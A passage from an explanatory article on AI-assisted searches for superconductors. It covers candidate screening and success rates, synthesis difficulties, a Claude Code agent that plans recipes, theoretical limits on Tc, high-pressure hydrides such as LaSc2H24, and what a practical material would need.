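The paper reports no new experiments, but its candidates have an advantage over most of the 68,000. Someone has already made them, so there should be a recipe. YRu3B2 was also already a known compound.

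A team at Tulane University and Oak Ridge National Laboratory plans to use AI to look for more superconductors. According to Chemical Processing, it has $750,000 from a US federal programme to spend over nine months. By March 2027 it hopes to show that AI can identify at least a handful of existing materials that superconduct. It will make these materials again and test them, because team member Daniel Straus, a chemist, considers it impossible to predict a new superconductor "just" by computation.

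### Comparing the searches

| Search | Materials screened | Candidates | Compositions tried | New superconductors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperC, 1:3:2 family | about 550,000 | 428 above 1 K | at least 2 | 2 |
| Gibson and colleagues | 1.3 million | 741 above 5 K | 2 | 2 |
| Prakash and colleagues | 34,027 | 773 above 5 K | 18 | none as predicted |
| Li and colleagues | 2.4 million | 68,000 | 7 and a control | 6 |
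| Bercx and colleagues | 4,533 metals | 24 above 10 K | none | none |

The candidates in the table rest on different evidence. Li and colleagues predicted theirs with a neural network, while the others have each been evaluated with a DFPT calculation, as were the 545 candidates from the 2023 search by Cerqueira, Sanna and Marques.

Only four of the ten new superconductors were selected from the roughly 70,000 candidates on the lists in the third column: YRu3B2, the two beryllium compounds and Zr3ScRe8. SuperC's list did not include LuRu3B2, and Li and colleagues chose their other five before they had a list.

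At the pace of Hosono's project in Japan, which examined about 1,000 materials in four years, testing all 70,000 would take 280 years.

### How many candidates are wrong?

The few compounds that laboratories have made poorly represent the rest, because researchers pick those most likely to work. Old measurements are more useful because the chemists who took them didn't know what a model would later predict.

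Li and colleagues found clear results in the literature for 543 materials with a predicted Tc above 4 K. Only 158 (29%) were superconductors. The share rose with the predicted Tc, from 16% at the low end to 72% above 15 K. The model is therefore useful for ranking materials, but a material with a predicted Tc of 5 K is probably not a superconductor.

The share was 92% for Bercx and colleagues. They had run detailed calculations on every compound, which probably explains part of the difference. Li and colleagues may also have found more of the negative results, which are often hard to find because they appear in papers on other subjects.

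Some of the 385 failures may be superconductors, as YRu3B2 turned out to be. But unpublished failures could put the true share of superconductors below 29%.

If 29% of the 68,000 candidates superconduct, about 20,000 of them are superconductors, but this estimate is very rough. The candidates also had to pass the classifier, which should raise the share, but many are crystals that nobody has made and that may be impossible to make. Even so, thousands of superconductors plausibly remain to be found, as Aalto's headline suggests. Most would probably have a low Tc and be variants of known superconductors.

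Failed attempts to make a compound are even harder to count. SuperC has not said whether it tried to make any other compounds, and among these searches only Prakash and colleagues described a large batch of attempts in detail. Such results would be easier to judge if researchers decided in advance what counts as a success. *Generating is not discovering* (2026) proposes a pre-registered test for superconductors suggested by AI, calibrated on six known superconductors and one material that doesn't superconduct.

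### Why stability on paper is not a recipe

Most compounds that chemists have made are close to the hull. Pires and colleagues checked the products of thousands of published recipes and found 59% on the Alexandria hull and 92% within 50 meV per atom of it. But many compounds close to the hull may be impossible to make.

One reason is that the hull applies at absolute zero, while chemists make materials at high temperatures, which favour disorder. The Florida team's MoNbTa2 was 12 meV per atom below the hull, so it should have been stable, but the three metals mixed at random. At 2,000 K, well below the melting point of such an alloy, complete random mixing lowers the free energy by about 180 meV per atom, which can outweigh the ordered crystal's small energy advantage. As the alloy cools, its atoms soon move too slowly to rearrange into the ordered crystal.

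The hull can also be incomplete, because the database may lack a compound's real competitors. Prakash and colleagues found no known ordered compounds in nearly two thirds of the two-metal combinations relevant to their candidates. They suspect that their model may have been finding gaps in the data instead of new materials. Even where the competitors are known, standard DFT energies are typically wrong by tens of meV per atom, about the margin by which most compounds are stable.

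Other phases can form while the intended one is being made. Pires and colleagues give the example of barium titanate (BaTiO3), which manufacturers make by heating barium carbonate with titanium dioxide. The carbonate breaks down into barium oxide, which reacts with barium titanate that has already formed and turns it into Ba2TiO4. The Ba2TiO4 then has to react with the remaining titanium dioxide to form BaTiO3, so the sample is a mixture if the heating stops too early.

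Measuring can also be slow. Below about 1 K, a laboratory needs a specialised refrigerator, which can take many hours to cool a few samples. The Florida team lowered each sample into liquid helium inside a simple magnetic probe, which showed in about ten minutes whether the sample superconducted above 4.2 K. This is a good first test when the only goal is a higher Tc, but it would have missed five of the ten new superconductors, including both of SuperC's.

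### Feeding results back into the search

A failed synthesis is useful if researchers use it to inform the next prediction. In a closed-loop search, they test a model's suggestions, add the results to the training data and use the retrained model to generate new suggestions.

*Closed-loop machine learning for discovery of novel superconductors* (2022) describes four such cycles, which led to one new superconductor, made of zirconium, indium and nickel, and five known ones that were missing from the training data. The paper, published three years before SuperC made YRu3B2, calls this the first discovery of a new superconductor guided by machine learning. The loop also helps with a bias in the data. Databases contain too many compounds from a few popular families, because once someone finds a superconductor, others test its relatives.

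Another kind of loop improves the recipe. *Synthesizing like a chemist* (2026) combines a language model that extracts advice from the literature with a camera that characterises samples quickly by recording many wavelengths of light. After each round, an algorithm uses the results to choose the next conditions, balancing those similar to what has worked against those nobody has tried. The system is designed for new inorganic materials in general, not specifically for superconductors.

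### Agents that plan a synthesis

Marques's group is working on the step before the first experiment. Pires and colleagues calculated what should happen when any two of the 193,416 stable compounds in Alexandria come into contact. Of the 18.7 billion pairs, 17.4 billion react and 1.3 billion can coexist. The calculation took only 15,533 core-hours because the energies were already in the database.

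The results help chemists choose both ingredients and equipment, since a crucible must not react with the sample. For barium titanate, 688,006 pairs of ingredients would put all the barium and titanium into the product. Only 284 of them leave a by-product that is easy to remove, and six leave no by-product. Four of these six are known recipes, and one of the other two comes from an error in the database.

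When the team ranked such recipes by energy release alone, the ranking did worse than chance at picking out the ones chemists had used. The most energetic reactions involve ingredients that chemists avoid handling in air. When the team instead favored few ingredients and a gentle reaction, the real recipe ranked first in 44% of cases and in the top ten in 92.5%.

The group therefore gave the reactions to its Claude Code agent, which can also read papers and look up prices, boiling points and hazards. In one test, the researchers asked it for an untried solar-cell material that a laboratory could make. The agent first considered SrSnS2, but the best reaction for making it releases only 6 meV per atom. The agent rejected the compound because strontium and tin would probably mix at random at furnace temperatures, the same problem that spoiled the Florida samples.

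It then chose Sr2ZnP2 and wrote a plan that specified the proportions of the elements, a crucible of boron nitride, graphite or magnesium oxide, and a pause near 400 °C to use up the phosphorus before heating to 900–1,000 °C. The plan also included a warning that the product gives off phosphine, a poisonous gas, on contact with water, and a list of impurities to look for with X-rays. All of this took 4 minutes and 20 seconds.

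Without the reaction data and the group's written procedures, the same agent found another candidate but could not calculate whether its recipe would work. With only a web search, it suggested a compound that others had already studied, and it adapted the recipe from one for a related compound. The group ran each version once, so the results don't show how reliable each one is.

No laboratory has yet tested the plans in the paper. The reaction data cover only ordered compounds at absolute zero, but many candidate superconductors are mixtures of similar metals in which disorder is the main risk. For these mixtures, the agent has to estimate the effect of heat separately, as it did for SrSnS2.

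## Could this kind of search lead to a room-temperature superconductor?

A search like SuperC's is unlikely to find a superconductor that works at room temperature and ordinary pressure. It can only find materials whose electrons pair through phonons. Theorists have calculated a Tc of up to around 130 K for such materials at ordinary pressure, but nobody has made the ones with the highest values. At more than two million atmospheres, experimenters have already reached room temperature with a compound that theorists had predicted.

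### How quickly the numbers fall

The 2023 training set of Cerqueira, Sanna and Marques suggests how rare a high Tc is. About 10% of its 6,912 compounds had a calculated Tc above 5 K, but only two, or 0.03%, exceeded 40 K. Cerqueira and colleagues found that the number of compounds falls roughly exponentially with Tc up to 20 or 25 K, and their fitted curve drops by a factor of ten for every 8.6 K.

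Päivi Törmä hopes machine learning will let researchers process billions of materials. The table applies the curve to one billion materials, assuming the share above 5 K is the same as in the training set.

| Tc above | Expected number in a billion compounds |
|---|---|
| 5 K | 98 million |
| 20 K | 1.7 million |
| 40 K | 8,000 |
| 77 K | 0.4 |
| 300 K | 4 × 10⁻²⁷ |

A billion compounds would probably not include one that superconducts when cooled with liquid nitrogen. Researchers would have to screen about 3 × 10³⁵ compounds to expect to find one room-temperature superconductor.

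The lower rows of this table are unreliable because the curve is already wrong at 40 K, where it predicts 0.06 compounds in the training set and there were two. Two compounds are also too few to estimate a rate well, and most of the extreme values in the data turned out to be false positives caused by very soft vibrations.

The upper rows are doubtful for a different reason. About 3% of the training set had a Tc above 10 K. At that rate, the 191,528 metals in the rest of the search would have included about 5,900 such compounds, but the team found roughly 330. The model may have missed most of them, but the training set was also richer in such compounds because the team had favoured metals with a high density of states and fast vibrations. A billion new compounds would mostly be less promising than the training set, and many would be too unstable to make.

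The main problem with extrapolating the curve is that it describes mostly ordinary compounds of metals with other metals, and compounds of very light elements can behave differently. Marques's group later calculated a Tc above 100 K for two hydrides, though by the curve fewer than one compound in a trillion would have a Tc that high. The statistics are a good reason not to expect much from screening more ordinary metal compounds, but they can't be used to predict the Tc of an unusual one.

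### What the laws of physics allow

Some physicists have tried to find the limit from first principles. Trachenko, Monserrat and colleagues (2024), in *Upper bounds on the highest phonon frequency and superconducting temperature*, started from how fast an atom in a solid can vibrate. The frequency is highest when the bonds are strong and the atom is light. They took the Rydberg energy, 13.6 electronvolts, as the typical strength of a bond, and the proton as the lightest possible nucleus. This gives

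ω_max = E_R × √(m_e / m_p) = 3,680 K

where E_R is the Rydberg energy expressed as a temperature, m_e is the electron's mass and m_p is the proton's. For comparison, the Debye temperature of diamond is 2,240 K.

Tc is then a fraction of this frequency that rises with the coupling constant λ. Very strong coupling makes the crystal unstable, so Trachenko and colleagues put the fraction at 0.1 to 0.2, which corresponds to a λ of about 1 to 2. This gives an upper limit on Tc of 370 to 740 K, which they present as an order-of-magnitude estimate. The limit allows superconductivity at room temperature, but it doesn't show that any material comes close.

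Even limits of this kind may not be strict. Hofmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2021), in *Heuristic bounds on superconductivity and how to exceed them*, constructed theoretical models in which Tc can be arbitrarily large compared with the phonon frequency, and others that break two further proposed limits. They still consider the limits useful in many situations. Theorists can choose any interactions for a model, including ones that would make a real crystal unstable.

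### What 20,000 calculated metals suggest

Marques's group answered the argument from fundamental constants in *The Maximum Tc of Conventional Superconductors at Ambient Pressure* (Gao, Cerqueira and colleagues, 2025), which examined electron-phonon calculations for more than 20,000 metals. Some of these metals had vibrations with frequencies above 3,680 K, but those vibrations did little for superconductivity. In AgTl2H2, for example, pairs of hydrogen atoms vibrate against each other at about 5,400 K and contribute almost nothing to λ.

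Tc depends on ω_log, the average vibration frequency that gives more weight to vibrations with strong coupling. Gao and colleagues found that ω_log rarely exceeds 1,800 K. With an ω_log of 1,800 K and a λ of 2, McMillan's formula gives a Tc of 260 K, which is below room temperature.

Even 260 K may be too high. The paper cites NaNiH3 and some boron-doped forms of carbon as compounds with an ω_log above 1,800 K, but its supplement lists only 1,090 K for NaNiH3 and 1,193 K for the carbon compound BC11. The supplement is probably right, because its ω_log for another compound, B2C8Cl, reproduces the paper's Tc of 55 K, while the main text's value does not. With an ω_log of 1,200 K, the same formula gives a Tc of about 170 K, or 195 K with the correction for strong coupling.

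No compound in the data combined such a high ω_log with a λ of 2. Fast vibrations raise ω_log but lower λ, and the values in the supplement show this trade-off. The ideal material would have a single, very fast kind of vibration that couples very strongly to the electrons, but Gao and colleagues doubt that such a material can exist.

| Compound | λ | ω_log | Calculated Tc | Distance to the hull, per atom |
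|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaNiH3 | 0.16 | 1,090 K | 0 K | 14 meV |
| BC11 | 0.55 | 1,193 K | 24 K | 225 meV |
| B2C8Cl | 3.28 | 294 K | 96 K | 989 meV |
| Li2AgH6 | 3.78 | 338 K | 132 K | 319 meV |

The Tc values in the table come from solving the full equations of superconductivity, which give higher values than McMillan's formula when coupling is strong. For Li2AgH6, the team also calculated the repulsion between electrons instead of assuming a μ*, and obtained 109 K or 83 K, depending on the method. For the related compound Li2AuH6, they obtained 116 K and 91 K. Gao and colleagues conclude that conventional superconductors at ordinary pressure might reach 100 to 120 K, and that room temperature is "extremely unlikely".

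This conclusion is awkward for SuperC. Marques is one of its members, the Keele Foundation paid for part of both projects, and the paper acknowledges discussions with the consortium.

However, the estimate depends on which compounds the group has calculated. In November 2025, *Predicted high-Tc superconductivity above 130 K in metastable cubic MH4 compounds*, which Marques also co-authored, reported predictions above the February limit. Another increase of that size wouldn't be surprising, particularly since large searches mostly cover crystals with few atoms in the repeating unit. But room temperature is more than twice 130 K.

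Stability is the more serious obstacle. Li2AgH6 is 319 meV per atom above the hull and Li2AuH6 is 172, while most searches consider only compounds within 50 or 100. Across the whole dataset, the compounds with the highest Tc tended to be less stable. Gao and colleagues explain that hydrides tend to be most stable when they are insulators or semiconductors, so making one metallic raises its energy. In boron-doped carbon, the boron atoms strain the stiff diamond-like framework.

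Metals made of heavier atoms avoid some of this instability but vibrate too slowly. For example, *Absence of near-ambient superconductivity in LuH2±xNy* (2023) uses McMillan's formula to show that with a Debye temperature of 500 K and a μ* of 0.13, a Tc of 100 K would require a λ of about 12, which no stable crystal could have. SuperC's YRu3B2 has a Debye temperature of only about 420 K, so its close relatives are unlikely to superconduct anywhere near room temperature.

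### Room temperature under pressure

High pressure can hold together crystals that would otherwise fall apart. One such crystal, the lanthanum hydride LaH10, had held the record for Tc since 2019, at 250 to 260 K. In October 2025, Song, Ma and colleagues at Jilin University in China reported a Tc of up to 298 K (25 °C) in LaSc2H24. Their paper, *Room-Temperature Superconductivity at 298 K*, describes the material as the first room-temperature superconductor.

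The same group had predicted the compound with a program that searches for the most stable arrangement of atoms. Scandium is lighter and smaller than lanthanum, and in the predicted crystal the two metals sit in separate cages of hydrogen atoms. The calculated Tc was 296 K at 250 gigapascals (GPa), almost exactly what the group later measured.

To make LaSc2H24, the team squeezed a lanthanum-scandium alloy between two diamonds, together with ammonia borane, which releases hydrogen when heated by a laser. Calculations indicated that LaSc2H24 should be stable from 167 GPa, but attempts below 200 GPa and about ten more between 200 and 250 GPa didn't produce the higher Tc. It appeared only at about 260 GPa, or 2.6 million atmospheres.

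The evidence is good. Resistance fell to zero in two of the pressure cells, and a magnetic field of 9 tesla lowered the transition temperature by about 11 K, as it should in a superconductor. X-rays showed the metal atoms in the predicted positions. The one important gap is that the team couldn't measure the Meissner effect, because the samples were only 10 to 20 micrometres across. X-rays can't locate the hydrogen atoms, so the team inferred their number from the volume of the crystal.

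Caution is reasonable because an earlier claim failed. In 2023 another group reported superconductivity at 294 K in lutetium hydride with added nitrogen, at only about 1 GPa. *Absence of near-ambient superconductivity in LuH2±xNy* reports that tests of the material showed no superconductivity. The claim for LaSc2H24 is much more plausible, since theory predicted both its structure and its Tc, and it belongs to a family with many confirmed superconductors.

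The hydrides are still not useful outside a laboratory. *Superconducting Lithium Hydride in a Chemical Capacitor Setup* gives the typical volume of superconducting material in such experiments as less than a hundred-thousandth of a cubic millimetre. LaSc2H24 also starts to break down when the pressure falls below about 194 GPa.

### A search through 36 million hydrides

Machine learning has greatly expanded the search for such hydrides. In *Discovery of High-Temperature Superconducting Ternary Hydrides via Deep Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for compounds of hydrogen with two other elements at 200 GPa. They trained a machine-learned potential on 218,349 DFT calculations, used it in place of DFT to relax more than 36 million structures, and then applied a series of filters.

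| Requirement | Structures left |
|---|---|
| None (all structures generated) | 36,292,030 |
| Within 50 meV per atom of the hull, according to the potential | 262,985 |
| Fairly high symmetry | 9,984 |
| More than 75% of the hydrogen not bound in H2 molecules | 5,903 |
| No strong imaginary phonon modes, according to the potential | 4,674 |
| Within 50 meV per atom of the hull, according to DFT | 2,429 |

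The last filter removed almost half of the remaining structures. The potential's average error was 37.5 meV per atom, not much less than the 50 meV limit, so the selection was only rough.

The team then attempted the full electron-phonon calculation for 480 of the 2,429 compounds, choosing simple crystals in which hydrogen supplied many of the electrons at the Fermi level. The calculation succeeded for 202 of them, and 100 had a calculated Tc above 200 K. The team used the results to train a model that predicts Tc with an average error of 20 K, then ranked the other 1,949 compounds by predicted Tc and by stability. It ran calculations on 153 of the highest-ranked compounds and found 44 more with a Tc above 200 K.

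It is hard to tell how much the Tc model helped. Its success rate of 44 out of 153 (29%) was better than 100 out of 480 (21%) but worse than 100 out of 202 (50%), and the paper doesn't make clear which comparison is right. The comparison is also complicated because the first batch had already included many of the most obvious candidates. The machine-learned potential made the bigger difference, because relaxing 36 million structures with DFT would have been impractical.

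Of the 144 hydrides with a calculated Tc above 200 K, 129 were new. Twelve had a calculated Tc near or above room temperature, the highest being 372 K for Li2NaH17. Eight of the hydrides were on the convex hull, but the highest Tc among those was 237 K, so even at 200 GPa no candidate was both fully stable and close to room temperature. The calculations also left out anharmonic motion, which can be large for hydrogen. Hydrides are still a far more promising place to look for a high Tc than the kagome metals, if high pressure is acceptable.

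Hydrides have been disappointing at ordinary pressure so far. *Search for thermodynamically stable ambient-pressure superconducting hydrides in the GNoME database* (2026) notes that the few known to superconduct under these conditions typically have a Tc below 10 K. Marques's group had earlier screened more than a million compounds and predicted that about 50 would have a Tc above 20 K.

### Can a high-pressure state survive without the pressure?

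Whether the best predictions become useful depends largely on metastable materials, which, like diamond, last even though a more stable form exists. In *The path to room-temperature superconductivity* (March 2026), Prasankumar, Julian and fourteen colleagues set out a plan for the field in which such materials are central. They argue that no physical law rules out room-temperature superconductivity at ordinary pressure, and that it is closer than ever.

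Prasankumar and colleagues divide the work into two challenges. The Prediction Challenge is that theorists can now predict many superconductors with a high Tc, but chemists can't make most of them. Studies often show that a crystal has no imaginary phonon modes but pay too little attention to competing compounds. Prasankumar and colleagues want researchers to calculate these compounds properly, predict a recipe along with each material, and feed failed attempts back into the models. One of their examples is the hydride Mg2IrH6, for which several groups have predicted a high Tc at ordinary pressure that nobody has demonstrated.

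The Engineering Challenge is to raise the Tc of materials that already exist. Experimenters have done this by adding or removing electrons, squeezing or stretching the crystal, joining two materials, making very thin layers or wires, and shining light on a sample. Each method has raised Tc in some materials, but researchers can rarely predict its effect on a particular one, so it is hard to choose between methods, let alone combine them.

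Prasankumar and colleagues have a stake in the outcome. A fund managed by the company Intellectual Ventures sponsored their work, and their paper lists four patents or patent applications on superconductors. Two of the sixteen authors, Michael Hutcheon and Chris Pickard, also helped to derive the limit from fundamental constants. But the group disagrees with Gao and colleagues less than it seems. Both groups accept that physics allows a higher Tc and that the promising compounds are unstable, but they differ on whether anyone will find a way round the instability.

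One possible way is pressure quenching, the sudden release of pressure that produced the 151 K record in a mercury cuprate. In February 2025, Gao and colleagues called this route unproved and highly speculative for hydrides and boron–carbon compounds. By then, the Houston group that later set the record had used it to keep a Tc of about 40 K in iron selenide and then about 10 K in Bi0.5Sb1.5Te3, which doesn't normally superconduct at ordinary pressure.

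To set the record, Deng and colleagues in Houston raised the cuprate's Tc to 158 K at 18.9 GPa, then released the pressure at 4.2 K, which left a Tc of 151 K. In another experiment, they released the pressure at 77 K and the Tc was only 139 K afterward. One sample showed a drop in resistance starting at 172 K, but the drop disappeared the next time they cooled the sample, and they couldn't reproduce it.

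Deng and colleagues also removed a quenched sample from the pressure cell and found that about 78% of it superconducted at about 140 K. This is useful evidence because the record itself is based on a drop in resistance, which a thin superconducting path through the sample could cause. Another sample kept its high Tc for at least three days at 77 K.

The cuprate result doesn't prove that quenching would work for hydrides. The cuprate's crystal structure does not change under pressure, and the team attributes its higher Tc after quenching to strain or defects that remain in the crystal. A quenched hydride would have to keep both its hydrogen and a crystal structure that normally exists only under pressure. LaSc2H24 seems to lose hydrogen gradually as the pressure drops. Quenching might be more likely to work for compounds that form at lower pressure, such as SrB3C3, a superconductor that chemists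 have already recovered at ordinary pressure.

### The superconductors these calculations leave out

The mercury cuprate and its closest competitors at ordinary pressure are all unconventional superconductors. Those competitors now include a newer family, the nickelates. *Superconductivity onset above 60 K in ambient-pressure nickelate films* (2026) reports a transition that begins above 60 K, higher than the record of about 55 K for the iron-based superconductors. These films need exactly the right strain and oxygen content, which a search over chemical formulas would not reveal.

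A DFPT calculation covers only pairing by phonons, so it can't be expected to find superconductors that pair electrons in other ways. Searches of this kind also discard insulators and magnets at the first step, which would probably remove the parent compounds of the cuprate superconductors.

Without a theory to calculate the pairing, theorists also struggle to say how high Tc could go. Prasankumar and colleagues cite as a hopeful sign evidence that some electrons in cuprates pair up well above Tc. They write that most physicists think the pseudogap consists of such pairs. The experiment that McRae described in October suggests instead that the pseudogap competes with superconductivity. If so, the pseudogap is weaker evidence that a much higher Tc is within reach.

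A model can be trained on measured Tc values even when the mechanism of superconductivity is unknown, but there are few suitable data. *Siamese foundation models for crystal structure prediction* (2026) describes models trained first on general crystal data and then on the SuperCon database. The usable part of SuperCon contained 1,017 ordered superconductors with a known structure and 748 without one. One of the models generated the missing structures. This is a sensible way to enlarge a small dataset, although an error in a generated structure would carry over into the predicted Tc.

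Such models can probably help improve a known family of superconductors, but, as Prasankumar and colleagues point out, finding a new family is a different problem. A good test would be to remove every iron-based superconductor from the training data and see whether the model still ranks any of them highly. Until a model passes such a test, there is little reason to think it could have predicted the unexpected discoveries that set most of the temperature records.

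SuperC also hopes to find materials with a very flat band, where quantum geometry lets the electron pairs move. The limit of 100 to 120 K would not necessarily apply to such a material, because its Tc would depend differently on the attraction between electrons. But in its published screening the consortium looks for ordinary phonon pairing, and the geometric mechanism plays very little part in its two new compounds.

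### What a useful material needs besides Tc

A material with a Tc of exactly room temperature would be of little use at room temperature. According to the curve that SuperC fitted to its critical fields, the upper critical field at 300 K would be only 3% of its value at absolute zero for a material with a Tc of 310 K, and 28% for one with a Tc of 400 K. The current the material can carry falls similarly, so for most uses Tc would have to be well above 300 K.

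In *How Close Are We to Superconductors That Are Actually Practical?*, Lee (2026) asked several researchers what a practical superconductor needs besides a high Tc. Zi-Kui Liu of Pennsylvania State University listed stability near ordinary pressure, tolerance of high currents and magnetic fields, mechanical strength, large-scale manufacture and an acceptable price. He knows of no material that combines all of these with a high Tc, and declined to predict when one might be found. Deng and his colleague Paul Chu said that quenched materials still have to carry useful currents as wires, tapes or films. Their record samples were about a tenth of a millimetre across.

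Searches based on Tc provide little information about these properties. The current a wire can carry depends on defects that hold magnetic field lines in place, but the calculations usually assume a perfect crystal. Gao and colleagues do consider defects in Li2AgH6, and think they would harm its superconductivity less than they would in many other materials. Cost could still be a problem, because the compound contains silver and a closely related one contains gold. A filter for cost would be easy to add to any search, and one for brittleness would be harder but worth trying.

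Hanyu Liu, who worked on both LaSc2H24 and the search through 36 million hydrides, told Lee that a room-temperature superconductor for consumer electronics is unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. SuperC's deadline is 2033, seven years away. The consortium promises only to look for a material by then, not to have it in products, but even that seems very optimistic given its own members' calculations.

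Törmä's claim about energy is also too strong. In Aalto University's press release, she says that global energy consumption "could be slashed" if a room-temperature superconductor replaced ordinary conductors in uses like computers and data centres. By the university's own figures, computing and communications cause 2 to 4% of the world's carbon emissions. Eliminating all of those emissions would be worthwhile, but it would cut the total by only a few percent, and superconducting wires would eliminate only part of them. Much of the energy a chip uses is lost in charging and discharging its circuits through transistors, and this would happen even if the wires had no resistance. Avoiding that loss would require circuits built from superconducting switches.

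Even a smaller rise in Tc could save energy by making cooling easier. A perfect refrigerator in a room at 300 K needs 70 watts of power to remove one watt of heat at 4.2 K, 14 watts at 20 K, and about 3 at 77 K. Real refrigerators need several times more. Cerqueira and colleagues found that 0.2 to 0.5% of their training set had a Tc between 20 and 30 K, and that compounds of nitrogen and sulphur, both cheap elements, did better than those of boron and carbon. A ductile superconductor made from common metals, with a Tc near 30 K, could replace niobium alloys in some magnets. A search based on phonons has a realistic chance of finding one.
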